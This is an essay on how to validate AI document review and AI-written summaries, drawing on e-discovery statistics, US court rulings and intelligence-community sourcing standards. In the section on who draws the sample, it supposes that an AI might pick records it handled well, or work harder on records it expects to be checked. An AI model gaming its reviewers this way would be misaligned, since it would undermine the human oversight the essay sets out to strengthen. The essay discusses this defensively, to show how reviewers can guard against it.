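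An elusion rate of 0.4% (the share of discarded documents that are relevant) does not mean a recall of 99.6% (the share of relevant documents that were found). Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, in *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review* (2026), warn against this misreading with an example of 500,000 documents, of which about 10,000 are relevant. A sample of 1,500 discarded documents contains 10 relevant ones, which gives an elusion rate of 0.67% but a recall of only about 67%, with a range from 41% to 83%.

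The reviewer can also work back from the recall they need to a sample size. *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size*, a post from the e-discovery association ACEDS, recommends this approach. To be confident that recall is at least 90%, the reviewer must rule out having missed more than about 6,200 records, which would be an elusion rate above 0.67%. If the true rate is around 0.4%, that takes a sample of about 3,500 records.

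### What a clean sample proves

Suppose none of the 1,500 records describes the failure. If 0.2% of the unmarked records did, the chance of drawing 1,500 without one would be 0.998¹⁵⁰⁰, or about 5%. So the reviewer can be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than 0.2%, which still allows for up to about 1,900 missed records. Ahmadia and colleagues give a shortcut called the rule of three, which divides 3 by the size of a sample with no failures to get the highest plausible rate.

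This result is reassuring for a common failure. If the AI found 56,000 records and missed at most 1,900, its recall is at least 97%. The same method proves very little about a rare failure. Suppose the AI lists only 600 overheating cases, all genuine, and a sample of 1,500 from the remaining records contains none. Those remaining records could still include about 2,000 cases, so recall could be as low as 23%. To show that recall was at least 95%, the reviewer would have to read a sample of about 90,000 records and find no missed cases, which would take 1,500 hours.

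### Frequencies and single records

Sampling works best when the conclusion depends on how often something happens. An AI that leaves out one record in 25 can make a 6% failure rate look like 2%. But a random sample of 1,500 records from the whole database would contain about 90 failure reports if the rate were 6% and about 30 if it were 2%, so the reviewer would be very unlikely to confuse the two, whatever the AI had chosen to show and whatever its reasons.

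Suppose one repair note among the 930,000 describes a heater that caught fire again after a technician had replaced the cord and tested the new one. That note could undermine the case against the cord. A random sample of 1,500 would have about a 1 in 620 chance of including it. For a 95% chance, the reviewer would have to read 95% of the records. Even if 300 notes about extension leads were scattered through the full million records, a sample of 1,500 would have only about a 36% chance of including any of them, and a reviewer who saw one would probably take it for an oddity.

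If the AI's case depends on a decisive record that it has found, the reviewer can open that record instead of relying on a sample. A case that depends on there being no such record, such as a report that nobody has died, is harder to check. A search for deaths is much more likely to find one than a random sample is, though it could miss a death that a technician described in unexpected words.

### Who draws the sample, and when

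The reviewer, or software the reviewer controls, should draw the sample of 1,500 records only after the AI has saved its final list of marked and unmarked records. An AI that picked the sample itself could choose records it had handled well. An AI that knew in advance which records someone would check could take more care over those than over the rest. If the AI revises its list after seeing the result, the reviewer needs a fresh sample, for the same reason that Ahmadia and colleagues advise against validating a system on data used to train or tune it.

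The number of samples drawn matters too. If the AI had missed 930 records, about 22% of samples of 1,500 would include none of them. Someone who drew five samples and reported only the best could report one with no missed records 72% of the time.

The sample must also cover everything that could contain a missed record. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* (2026) gives a hypothetical case with 5,000,000 documents. Software selects 1,000,000 for human reviewers, who accept 250,000 and reject 750,000. A sample from the 4,000,000 that the software set aside suggests that 80,000 of those are relevant, which gives a recall of 250,000 out of 330,000, or 76%. But samples from the other two groups show that only 225,000 of the accepted documents are relevant and that the reviewers wrongly rejected 300,000. Recall is then 225,000 out of 605,000, or 37%. Some US courts have refused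 to accept a sample of the unreviewed documents alone.

The heater AI could lose records in a similar way before its analysis began, for instance by excluding 200,000 as duplicates. A reviewer who sampled only the records the AI had read and left unmarked would miss any failures among the excluded ones.

### Why impressions are a poor substitute

Without a sample, people can badly misjudge how much they have found. The best-known demonstration is *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System* (Blair and Maron, 1985), in which two lawyers and two paralegals searched just under 40,000 documents for the defence of a large corporate lawsuit. The lawyers wanted at least 75% of the relevant documents for each request, and a search ended only when the lawyer stated in writing that it had reached that level. On average, the searches had found 20% of the relevant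 documents.

Even that was an upper limit, because Blair and Maron sampled only the parts of the database that they expected to be rich in relevant documents, and any relevant documents elsewhere would have lowered recall further. They didn't sample the whole database because fewer than 2% of the documents were relevant to most requests, so a sample of manageable size would have given very imprecise estimates. They mixed the samples in with ordinary search results so that the lawyers wouldn't know which they were judging.

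Precision averaged 79%, so most of what the lawyers saw was useful. Grossman and Cormack (2020), in *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery*, conclude that people often mistake high precision for high recall. That explanation is plausible, but the 1985 data don't establish it. Precision was 85% in the searches that satisfied the lawyers at the first attempt, which was not statistically different from the average.

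### Who decides which records are relevant

Someone has to read and label each of the 1,500 records, and the result depends on who does it. In the heater example, the estimate of 3,720 missed records comes from six records labelled relevant. If the labeller mistakenly marked one in every 500 irrelevant records as relevant, about three of those six would be mistakes, and the true number missed would be nearer 1,900.

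Trained people disagree far more than that. Roitblat, Kershaw and Oot (2010), in *Document categorization in legal electronic discovery*, used documents that 225 attorneys had reviewed for a request from the US Department of Justice. Two new teams reviewed a random sample of 5,000. The original attorneys and a given new team agreed on only about 16% of the documents that either had called relevant. Each new team found roughly half of the documents that the original review had marked relevant. Two software systems did about as well, with somewhat better precision. Roitblat and colleagues concluded that software was no less accurate than a team of reviewers. But they measured accuracy against the original review, so their result shows only that the software disagreed with those attorneys no more than other reviewers did.

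The same two teams had much higher recall, 77% and 84%, when measured against labels in which a senior lawyer had settled their disagreements. Part of the improvement is automatic, because any label on which both teams agreed counted as correct.

For the recall decision, the labeller should use the head of product safety's definition of the failure and should not know how the AI classified each record. Ahmadia and colleagues suggest a further pass, in which the labeller sees the AI's answer wherever it differs from their own and logs every label they change. This catches the labeller's slips, but the AI's answers could then influence the labels used to grade it.

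### Machines against human reviewers

In *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient* (2011), Grossman and Cormack used results from a 2009 contest run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Two teams that used software did better than the contest's official assessors would have done by reading every document. Human recall ranged from 25% to 80% and averaged 59%. But the two teams were among the most successful in the contest, and Grossman and Cormack later noted that most of the software methods in it did worse than manual review.

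Those systems learned from documents that people had labelled, or followed rules that experts had written. Generative AI works from written instructions. The law firm Redgrave published a test of it in June 2026, using 45,004 documents from a public archive on the opioid industry. A document counted as relevant only if it contained evidence about compliance with, or breaches of, federal rules on marketing drugs and controlled substances. Keeling reports in *Results Are In*, on the website of the software's maker, Relativity, that the company's generative AI tool found 88% of the relevant documents with 18 hours of attorney time. A team of 24 people using Relativity's older learning software found 64% in 1,123 hours. The AI's precision was lower, at 29% against the team's 39%.

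An expert had labelled a random 1,000 documents without seeing the AI's answers, and judged 73 relevant. With so few relevant documents, the ranges for recall are wide, at 78% to 94% for the AI and 52% to 75% for the team. The team had estimated its own recall at 100% by sampling the documents that the older software had discarded. That sample couldn't show that the human reviewers had themselves rejected many documents the expert considered relevant.

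Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, argue that the headline comparison is unfair because people made the final decisions in one process and software made them in the other. If the human reviewers' labels decide the outcome in both, recall is 64% for the older software and 59.5% for the AI. If the software's choices decide it, recall is 97% and 88%. The 97% is less impressive than it looks because the older software had selected about three quarters of the collection. But they also compare the methods at other cut-offs and find that the differences are within the margin of error. A third method, trained on only 2,000 human labels, roughly matched the AI.

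With 73 relevant documents, finding no difference is weak evidence that there is none. Cormack and Grossman also own the trademark on "Continuous Active Learning", the family of methods that includes the third one. Still, their reanalysis makes it hard to credit the whole 24-point gap to generative AI. Ahmadia and colleagues, three of whom work at Relativity, cite another study with a larger gap, in which generative AI found 96% of the relevant documents and human reviewers found about 55%.

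The manufacturer can't predict recall on heater records from any of these figures. The opioid lawsuits received a lot of press coverage, which may have helped the AI, while a company's repair notes are private. The manufacturer would do better to measure recall on its own records.

### Errors of interpretation

An AI could find 94% of the failure records and still misunderstand them, for example by blaming the cord for damage that began in the thermostat. Neil Cameron, a legal technology analyst, made this objection in *Legalweek’s GenAI mock courtroom may be the warning nobody heeded* (March 2026), after the judge in a mock hearing at a legal conference approved an AI review based on its recall and precision. He argues that these figures measure retrieval, not whether the AI's summaries were faithful, whether its groupings were meaningful, or whether it was right to pursue some lines of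 argument and drop others.

The best reply is that recall and precision do test interpretation when it can be put as a yes-or-no question about a single record. The opioid test required legal judgment about each document, and Cameron accepts in a later article, *Gen AI TAR*, that AI can apply a complex standard of that kind. The manufacturer could ask the AI whether each failure record identifies the cord as the source of the heat, then have people answer the same question for a random sample without seeing the AI's answers. If the AI had systematically confused cords with thermostats, comparing the two sets of answers would show it.

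Generative AI also writes out its reasons for each label. Quinn Emanuel's *The Evolving Landscape of AI in Defensive Document Discovery* (2026) says these reasons let a person see why the software went wrong and correct its instructions. They may also persuade the person reading them. In the Redgrave test, the expert used the AI's reasons to review 151 documents that he had rejected but the AI had selected. He changed ten to relevant and six to borderline. Keeling counts the ten as documents the AI helped the expert find, and points out that he usually stood by his decision. Cameron replies that no higher authority judged whether the AI had corrected the expert or merely convinced him, and that nobody tested whether its reasons could persuade him to reject documents he had accepted.

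The AI's longer statements need a separate audit, because a sample of the unread records can show what the AI missed but not, for example, that its notes misquoted a technician. To test whether what the AI wrote is true, the reviewer has to sample its claims. Suppose the two-page report rests on working notes that contain 2,000 claims. The reviewer draws 300 at random, compares each with its source and finds no errors. By the rule of three, up to 1% of the claims, or about 20, could still be wrong. Even if all 2,000 were correct, the notes could still have left out extension leads.

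Claims also differ in importance, and the recommendation might depend on the one claim in 2,000 that is wrong. The reviewer should therefore check every claim that would overturn the recommendation if it were false, and sample only the rest. Cameron's objection still largely applies to the step from the claims to the recommendation. There is only one such step, so the reviewer can't sample it and has to judge the argument itself.

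## What do courts require when machines review the documents?

The manufacturer can sample its own records whenever it likes. In a lawsuit, the opposing side is usually the most eager to know what a search missed, but it can't open the records the search excluded. Since 2012, US judges have had to decide how much a party that searches with software must tell its opponent about the search.

Suppose a customer burned by the heater sues the manufacturer. During *discovery*, the stage of a US lawsuit in which each side obtains evidence from the other, the customer can request every record about overheating cords. The manufacturer's lawyers search the million records, decide which ones answer the request, and hand over those that aren't legally privileged. The customer doesn't see the rest. The manufacturer therefore has to look for evidence that could lose it the case, and it benefits from every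 damaging record it misses.

Some rules counteract this incentive. If a response is evasive or incomplete, the other side can ask the judge to compel a fuller one. Once that side shows that the information is relevant, the burden shifts to the objecting party, as the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Indiana explained in *Bell v. Pension Committee of ATH Holding Co* (2018). A lawyer must also sign the response to certify that it is based on a reasonable inquiry. This duty has never required a lawyer to read every document, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Federal magistrate judge treats LinkedIn's Relativity aiR workflow as TAR*.

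### How judges came to accept review software

Early technology-assisted review (TAR) software learned from documents that lawyers had labelled, then ranked the rest. Many lawyers doubted that courts would accept it until 2012, when Andrew Peck, then a magistrate judge in New York, approved it in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe*. He wrote that lawyers "no longer have to worry about being the 'first' or 'guinea pig'" (quoted in Toal, Chepiga and Gotler, *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles*, 2026).

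His approval required that the case involve a large volume of documents and that the lawyers follow a reasonable process with quality control, in proportion to the needs of the case (Peck, 2026, *Court greenlights generative AI for document review*). In 2015, in *Rio Tinto v. Vale*, he wrote that it was now "black letter law" that courts would permit TAR when the searching party wanted it. The usual reason for leaving the choice of method to that party is that it knows its own data best.

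It was less settled how much a party using machine review had to disclose about it. Peck noted in *Rio Tinto* that courts had split on the question where the parties had not agreed to be transparent, and a New York court said the same in 2017. *When the AI Is the Reviewer* (Berman, Ghavi and colleagues, 2026) shows that the disagreement has continued into the era of generative AI.

### Generative AI in the LinkedIn case

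In *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, subscribers accuse LinkedIn of monopolising professional social networking and overcharging them. On 15 May 2026 LinkedIn gave them 25 search strings (combinations of keywords) and disclosed that it would run Relativity aiR, a generative AI tool, on the documents that matched. The strings left 204,444 documents for aiR to review. When the subscribers asked for more detail, LinkedIn replied that it had used no training set, that aiR was making the final relevance decisions, and that people were checking samples from each category of aiR's decisions.

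The subscribers wanted the court to forbid the search strings and to make LinkedIn run aiR on all the files of the 19 employees concerned. They also wanted figures on aiR's performance, including its error rate, the number of human checkers and estimates of elusion (the share of set-aside documents that are relevant). Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused both requests in an order filed on 1 July 2026, which eDiscovery Today's *Discovery on Discovery Over Defendant's Use of Relativity aiR Denied* (2026) quotes at length.

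Beeler reasoned that the subscribers objected to filtering in general but had not argued that any of the 25 search strings was too narrow. Other courts had allowed keyword filters before TAR. Two employees' files came to about 800 gigabytes, and processing several terabytes for all 19 employees would be a substantial burden. But she ordered the parties to discuss the strings within 21 days and allowed the subscribers to return to court if they couldn't agree.

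She refused the figures for two reasons. The parties' protocol for electronic documents required LinkedIn only to disclose that it intended to use TAR, and she counted aiR as a form of TAR. The subscribers were also seeking "discovery on discovery", evidence about how an opponent had searched, which courts disfavour because it rarely bears on the merits of a case. To get it, a party must show a "specific deficiency" in what it has received, and "mere speculation" isn't enough. The only deficiency the subscribers had named was the size of the set, 204,444 documents.

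Peck, now at the law firm DLA Piper, calls this the first federal decision to accept generative AI for final relevance decisions. But the subscribers never objected to aiR making those decisions, so Beeler didn't have to rule on the point, and her order binds no other court. Britain's Competition Appeal Tribunal was more cautious in a December 2025 case against Meta. It declined to require or forbid AI review, and described AI that assists human reviewers as generally appropriate.

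### Showing a deficiency without the figures

The strongest criticism of the order is that the subscribers needed the figures to show a deficiency. As ComplexDiscovery points out, only the party that searched holds the data needed to measure elusion. Suppose the burned customer receives 56,000 records that describe the heater's failure. The customer can't tell from those records whether the manufacturer's AI found nearly all such records or only half of them.

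Beeler's best argument about cost doesn't answer this. It concerned the terabytes LinkedIn would have had to process without its search strings, but LinkedIn's people were already checking samples of aiR's decisions. If they had calculated an elusion rate from those samples, disclosing it would have cost little. A better defence is that disclosing one figure leads to demands for more. The subscribers could next have asked how LinkedIn drew the sample and who labelled it, and an estimate of recall can change a great deal depending on who labels the sample.

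ComplexDiscovery suggests that an opponent can also look for gaps by comparing the documents with those from other sources and by checking whether any employees' documents or parts of email conversations are missing. But that works only where someone outside the company holds part of the evidence, so it would miss a repair note that exists only in the manufacturer's database.

The search strings are easier to challenge, because an opponent can read them. The burned customer might notice that the manufacturer had searched for "overheat" but not for "scorched" or "melted", and could object without any figures. The figures on aiR could not have shown what the strings had excluded, because samples of aiR's decisions contain only documents that aiR received. Text searches can miss most of the relevant documents without the searchers noticing, as happened to the lawyers in Blair and Maron's study.

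Arnold & Porter's *Court Declines to Give Generative AI Review Special Scrutiny* (2026) defends the order by arguing that generative AI is only another "predictive engine" within the established TAR process. That is a reasonable argument against special rules for generative AI, but it doesn't settle whether a party should have to disclose its error rates, whatever technology it uses.

### Cases in which the other side could check

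Parties can agree to share what Beeler wouldn't compel. In *James v. Cerebras Systems*, in the same district and at about the same time, both sides agreed to exchange their AI instructions, validation results and elusion rates. A party that filtered documents before the AI review also had to disclose this, compare the number of hits with and without the filter, and let the other side sample the excluded documents. Minerva26's *You Can't Compel What You Didn't Negotiate* (2026) contrasts this agreement with the LinkedIn protocol, which dated from 2023 and mentioned only TAR. Like several law firms, it advises parties to negotiate for the figures at the start of a case. A party with little to offer in return may find this difficult.

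A court sometimes orders an audit without any such agreement. Passengers who allege sexual assault have sued Uber, and in June 2025 the court ordered some of them to produce information from their social media accounts. Their lawyers would decide which posts were relevant, but the court let Uber examine samples of the passengers' activity, learn which items the lawyers had marked as relevant, and negotiate over those it disputed. Favro's *2026 eDiscovery Guidance from 2025 Cases* reports that the court did this because the relevance of social media posts "may sometimes be a subjective question". The court acknowledged that this departed from traditional practice, in which the party that holds the documents decides which are relevant.

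Uber was checking lawyers' decisions about relevance, but relevance is no less subjective when an AI decides it. The opponent also doesn't have to prove a deficiency before this kind of audit, because the samples show whether there is one. But the audit lets an adversary see documents it would otherwise have no right to see. For the passengers, these were private posts that might have nothing to do with the case.

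In a separate case on 2 July 2026, the day after the LinkedIn order was filed, another judge in the district ordered Uber to give the Federal Trade Commission a random sample of the documents that Uber's reviewers had marked irrelevant when training its TAR software. The Commission had objected to the scope of what Uber was producing. LinkedIn had no training documents to sample. The nearest equivalent would be its written instructions to aiR. Berman and colleagues say it is still unclear whether courts will order parties to disclose such instructions, since lawyers' own review instructions are generally confidential.

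### Summaries that count as evidence

A jury, like the head of product safety, can't read a million repair records. Rule 1006 of the *Federal Rules of Evidence*, as amended in December 2024, lets a party use a summary, chart or calculation to prove what such records contain. The records must be admissible and too voluminous to examine conveniently in court, but the party doesn't have to introduce them into evidence. The party must let the other parties examine or copy the originals at a reasonable time and place, and the judge may order it to bring them to court.

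Some judges had been telling juries that these summaries were "not evidence". The amendment was meant to correct this. According to the accompanying note, a summary may often be the only evidence about the records that a jury will examine. The jury is then much like the head of product safety with a two-page report. Its main protection is that the opposing party, which wants the summary to be wrong, has been free to open any record behind it. A judge can also exclude an inaccurate or argumentative summary if it would do more harm than good.

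Rule 107 covers *illustrative aids*, which only help a jury understand other evidence. A diagram of where the cord enters the heater would be one. A table that counts 600 overheating cases would fall under Rule 1006 if the manufacturer used it to prove that the records contain that many. By the same test, the AI's report to the head of product safety serves as evidence, because the reviewer has no other account of most of the records.

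The right to inspect covers only the records that the summary describes. If a party summarised the 600 cord records and left out the 300 about extension leads, its opponent could check all 600 and find the summary accurate. The opponent would have to obtain the other 300 through discovery, where the party that holds the records searches for them.

### AI output without an expert

A party might also offer an AI's conclusion as evidence, such as a finding that a faulty cord caused a fire. If an expert witness gave the same opinion, Rule 702 would apply. The testimony would have to help the judge or jury, rest on sufficient facts, come from reliable methods, and reflect a reliable application of those methods to the case. A party could try to avoid these tests by calling a technician who had only typed in the question and printed the answer. Proposed Rule 707 would apply the same four tests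 to AI output that a party offers without an expert.

The proposal has stalled. When the judiciary published it for comment in August 2025, many people objected that the term "machine-generated evidence" was too broad. The American Association for Justice, a trial lawyers' group, feared that it would cover surveillance footage. Others worried that poorer litigants couldn't afford the experts they would need, while the Justice Department thought Rule 702 already covered the problem (Proskauer, *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*). In May 2026 the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) redrafted the rule instead of recommending it. It scheduled a conference with technical experts for 15 October, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports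 that officials are moving slowly toward shelving the judiciary's AI rules project.

The redraft is still informative about what judges might accept in place of an explanation. A party would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the AI reliably produced its output. If nobody could explain how the AI had reached its result, the judge should usually exclude it. But the party could overcome this by having an expert describe how the system was trained and by showing, for example through validation studies, that it has a low error rate. The committee also lists questions for the judge to consider:

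- Did anyone validate the system in circumstances similar to the case?
- Does it keep records that allow someone to reproduce or audit the output?
- Have people independent of the developer evaluated it, and do they and the opponent have access to it?

The heater AI could meet part of this standard. The manufacturer can use a random sample to validate how the AI reads repair notes, but it can't validate how the AI makes recall recommendations this way.

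The committee is also concerned that an opponent can't cross-examine an AI. An opponent could question a language model, but its answers would be more output from the system whose reliability is in dispute.

### Careful review without error rates

Courts also regulate how lawyers use AI to write. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) examines New York's rules and guidance. Since June 2026, judges there have been able to adopt a model rule for people who use AI in court filings. Under the rule, anyone who does so must understand each tool's "capabilities and limitations", review the filing carefully, and make sure that it contains no invented cases. By signing the filing, they certify that they reviewed it, and the court may sanction them if they didn't.

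Williams argues that nobody can judge how much review is enough without evidence on how often a tool fails at a particular task, how serious the failures are, and how likely a reviewer is to catch them. He finds no adequate evidence of this kind for legal work, and the state bar association has acknowledged that independent benchmarks are unavailable. The American Bar Association allows lawyers to check less when earlier testing gives them a reasonable basis for relying on a tool. But that leaves each lawyer to do the testing, and a lawyer who has found a tool accurate on short documents may wrongly assume it will be accurate on long ones.

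In Williams's view, legal institutions make up for the missing evidence with procedures such as training courses, checklists and mandatory review. He cites *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, in which a law firm's written policy required lawyers to verify AI output independently. One of its lawyers still filed documents containing invented material, and the court ordered the lawyer to attend training on AI. The policy did not specify how much checking the lawyer's AI tool needed for this task.

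That case only partly supports his argument, since a lawyer can look up a citation without knowing an error rate. The argument is stronger for omissions, because nothing in a brief shows which precedents are missing. Williams concludes that the only way to find them is to redo the work. That is true for a lawyer who reviews a draft alone, but in court the opposing lawyers do their own research and have good reason to cite a missing precedent.

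Williams also contrasts drafting with TAR, which sorts a fixed set of documents, so people can measure its recall and precision. He argues that statistical methods don't apply to a generated document because it is a single piece of writing, not a sample from a population. This is too strong if it means that nobody can measure the reliability of AI writing. A reviewer can sample the claims in a long report, and researchers can measure a tool's error rate across many documents, as Williams wants computer scientists to do. That rate still wouldn't show whether a particular brief had left out the decisive case.

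He studied rules and guidance rather than lawyers at work, so he doesn't show how often lawyers' reviews fail. A database he cites lists more than 2,293 incidents of AI hallucination in legal cases, but calculating a failure rate would also require knowing how many filings lawyers and litigants prepared with AI.

In document review, the searching party can calculate its error rates, but in the LinkedIn case Beeler did not require it to disclose them. This differs from the problem with AI-written briefs, for which error rates mostly don't exist.

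### What is missing when an AI advises its own user

Relativity aiR writes an explanation of each decision and an argument against that decision, according to Berman and colleagues. Beeler's reasons did not depend on these explanations. The law relies more on giving an opponent access to evidence, making a named person responsible, and punishing failures than on such explanations. An AI that advises its own user may face none of these checks.

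In the recall decision, nobody with an interest in proving the AI wrong can see the records. The cord supplier would search eagerly for the 300 cases attributed to an extension lead, because a recall could ruin its reputation. But the manufacturer has no duty to show the supplier anything, and the head of product safety may never hear the supplier's side. The manufacturer could give the supplier access, or choose an employee to argue against the recall and let that person search the whole database. An employee may argue less forcefully than a supplier with a contract to lose, especially if senior managers already favour a recall.

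The head of product safety can sign the decision, but can't honestly certify that the AI read a million records correctly. Lawyers have a similar difficulty when aiR makes the final decisions. ComplexDiscovery argues that their "reasonable inquiry" then consists mainly of instructing the AI, sampling its decisions and keeping records of the validation. The manufacturer could make a named person responsible for the same tasks. That person could sign a statement listing the AI's instructions, the records it excluded and the results of any random samples, all of which someone else could check later.

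Sanctions are harder to reproduce outside court. A court can punish a lawyer who files invented cases, as happened in *Mata v. Avianca*, but it can't fine an AI or take away its licence. The manufacturer could discipline the person who signed, but only if someone discovered the mistake. An unnecessary recall might never come to light, because there would be no fires afterwards whether or not the recall was needed. If the AI wrongly advised keeping the heater on sale, burned customers might sue and obtain in discovery the records that nobody outside the company could see when it made the decision.

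## How do intelligence agencies justify judgments from sources readers cannot see?

An official who receives an intelligence report often can't inspect the evidence behind it, whereas the head of product safety can open any repair record that the AI cites, and a litigant can often inspect the originals behind an opponent's summary. Analysts condense intercepted messages, satellite images, informants' accounts and public material into a few pages. The official rarely has time to read the underlying reports, and those reports may omit an informant's identity to protect that person.

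The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the US intelligence agencies, sets common rules for such reports. The rules grew out of an October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate, the agencies' most authoritative kind of joint assessment, which wrongly concluded that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. In 2004 Congress passed a law that made ODNI responsible for the quality of analysis, and this led to the present standards, according to *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* (McMahon, 2024).

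### Separating evidence from judgment

Intelligence Community Directive 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), contains nine standards for how analysts should reason and write. One requires them to describe the quality of their sources, including each source's access to the facts, motives and possible bias, and the chance that someone is deceiving the agency. Another requires them to distinguish information from assumptions and judgments. A report on the heater might do this as follows:

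- Information: 600 records describe an overheated cord.
- Assumption: the technicians could tell a faulty cord from a faulty extension lead.
- Judgment: a defect in the cord probably caused most of these cases.

An AI that wrote "600 heaters overheated because of faulty cords" would merge evidence, assumption and judgment, and the reviewer would have no reason to question the technicians' diagnoses. Under Directive 203, analysts should state an assumption when the argument depends on it and explain what follows if it is wrong. If the AI did the same, the head of product safety could telephone ten technicians and ask how they told the two faults apart, which takes much less time than reading records.

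Analysts should also assess plausible alternative explanations and, where appropriate, name *indicators*, observations that would make an explanation more or less likely. If extension leads cause the overheating, heaters plugged straight into the wall should rarely overheat. The reviewer can test this prediction on heaters that the AI's sources don't cover.

### Likelihood and confidence

To express how likely something is, analysts must use one of two sets of terms from Directive 203:

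| Probability | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | almost no chance | remote |
| 5–20% | very unlikely | highly improbable |
| 20–45% | unlikely | improbable |
| 45–55% | roughly even chance | roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | likely | probable |
| 80–95% | very likely | highly probable |
| 95–99% | almost certain | nearly certain |

The scale stops one writer's "likely" from meaning 51% and another's 95%, but some of the ranges are wide. If a recall is worth its cost only when the chance of a defect exceeds 70%, a reader told that a defect is "likely" still can't tell whether to order the recall. "Almost no chance" of a fatal fire could mean 1% or 5%, a fivefold difference in the expected number of deaths.

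*Confidence* depends on the basis for a judgment, including the quantity and quality of the sources and how well the analyst understands the subject. Someone who has tossed a coin 10,000 times and seen about 5,000 heads can put the chance of heads at 50% with high confidence. Someone handed a bent coin might also say 50%, but with low confidence, because they don't know which side the bend favours. Ten heads in a row should barely change the first estimate but change the second considerably.

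The difference affects whether to wait. If a defect is likely but the AI's confidence is low, examining returned heaters for a week might change the decision, but it would probably be a waste of time if confidence is high.

Under the directive, analysts must not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. If they write "we have high confidence that an attack is unlikely", a reader might remember only "high" or only "unlikely", or mistake the confidence level for a probability. It is clearer to write "An attack is unlikely. We have high confidence in this judgment because three independent sources support it." However, the directive has no scale for confidence, so two analysts with the same evidence could reasonably choose different levels.

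### What a source reference must contain

ODNI's Directive 206, *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, requires analysts to add a numbered endnote whenever they cite a source directly or whenever a specific judgment, alternative or confidence level depends on one. This resembles the definition of a faithful citation, since the source must have contributed to the conclusion. However, nobody can confirm from the endnote that it did.

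The endnote gives the source's producer, title and date, and an unambiguous label that a cleared reader can use to retrieve it. Analysts should cite the most original usable source, and must explain its relevance if it isn't obvious. They also write a *source descriptor*, a short account of what makes the source more or less credible.

ODNI strongly encourages a *source summary statement* for the collection as a whole. It should cover the sources' strengths and weaknesses, which sources matter most to the main judgments, and which ones meaningfully corroborate or contradict one another. In its statement, the heater AI might disclose that thirty of its forty quoted records came from one repair shop. The reviewer could open all forty without noticing this if each record showed only a technician's initials.

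The directive is less useful for showing what analysts searched and left out. Analysts may list background reading separately, but not merely to show how widely they looked. This keeps reports short and prevents padding, but the references don't record the search. Directive 203 does require analysts to address critical gaps in their information, which helps somewhat if they know about the gaps.

### How doubts about Curveball disappeared

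The 2002 estimate stated that Iraq had mobile facilities for making biological weapons. Nearly all the information about them came from an Iraqi chemical engineer in Germany, code-named Curveball, who had invented his story. Two official reports traced how his claims spread: the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's 2004 report on prewar intelligence about Iraq and the presidential WMD Commission's *Report to the President* (2005).

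German intelligence questioned Curveball but did not give the Americans direct access to him. It passed his accounts to the US Defense Intelligence Agency, which sent out almost 100 reports from him between January 2000 and September 2001 without trying to find out whether he was truthful. The only American intelligence official to meet him before the war thought he had a hangover and worried that he might be an alcoholic. The Senate committee found that the CIA had withheld important information about Curveball's reliability from many analysts who needed it.

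Other informants seemed to support Curveball. The Defense Intelligence Agency had declared one of them a fabricator in May 2002, but it had not recalled his earlier report, and the estimate relied on it. That autumn, a German official told a senior CIA officer that Curveball might be a fabricator too. CIA officers argued about this, and the agency's leaders later disputed how much of the argument had reached them.

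More of the uncertainty disappeared when the agencies addressed the public. The classified estimate introduced its main conclusion on biological weapons with "We judge that". The public version, released the same month, omitted those words, so a judgment became a statement of fact. In February 2003 the secretary of state, Colin Powell, told the United Nations Security Council that an eyewitness had supervised one of the mobile facilities. The eyewitness was Curveball, and Powell assured the council that "solid sources" supported every statement he made.

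Repeated summarising can lose details, but here people also failed to pass on what they knew. The later rules address some of these failures better than others. Under those rules, a source descriptor should have shown that the Americans had not vetted Curveball, and a source summary statement should have shown how much the claim depended on one man. The rule on separating information from judgment would count against dropping the words "We judge that".

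Under Directive 206, analysts must base their description of an intelligence source on the documents they received. If the collecting agency leaves its doubts out of those documents, an analyst can follow the rule and still repeat the omission. The directive also doesn't create a system for recalling false reports. Directive 203 requires analysts to tell readers about significant disagreements between analytic offices, but many of the doubts about Curveball came from the people who handled sources, not from another analytic office.

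The rules protect the public least, because agencies must remove sourcing information from reports they intend for public release. This protects informants, but readers can't tell whether a claim rests on ten people or one.

The heater AI could repeat the Curveball error even if none of its sources were secret. Suppose a technician at one repair shop misread a wiring diagram and blamed the cord in 100 cases. All 100 notes would be genuine and would support the AI's claim. A reviewer would need to know that they all came from one person, and that another technician had complained about that person's work in an email outside the database.

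### Citing open sources and AI tools

Analysts also use public web pages and data that companies sell. ODNI signed a standard for citing this material, ICS 206-01, on 2 December 2024, according to Federal News Network. It replaced a 2017 version that was not public, and it covers AI classifiers and generative AI.

Pangea Research explains in a guide to the standard that when a company resells data from elsewhere, analysts should identify the original owner and any changes made since. They should cite the most permanent copy available. If a source changes rapidly and shaped the conclusions, the agency must keep a record of it for at least a year. Otherwise, a reader might follow a correct citation and find that the page had changed.

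The standard treats an AI tool as a source whose reliability the reader must be able to assess. Zubic, in *ICS 206–01*, lists what analysts should disclose:

- the name of the tool or system,
- the model version and relevant settings,
- the origin of the training data, and
- measures of performance, such as precision and recall.

Mason's *Reliable and Verifiable OSINT* quotes an example from the standard for citing generative AI, in which the analyst names the platform and gives the full prompt, a request for a formal report on Beijing with citations from *National Geographic*. In GovCIO Media & Research's *IC Adopts New Standards for Open-Source Intelligence*, an ODNI adviser says analysts can also cite an AI's judgments or scores, along with how the system determined them.

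These disclosures would let the head of product safety see that the instructions were to "make the case for a recall", but they don't show which records the AI used. Similarly, the Beijing prompt doesn't identify the articles behind the answer, and running it again might produce a different answer. An AI didn't witness the events in a repair record, so citing it is closer to describing a method than to citing a witness, and the reader also needs a citation to the records. The performance figures are useful only if they come from a similar task.

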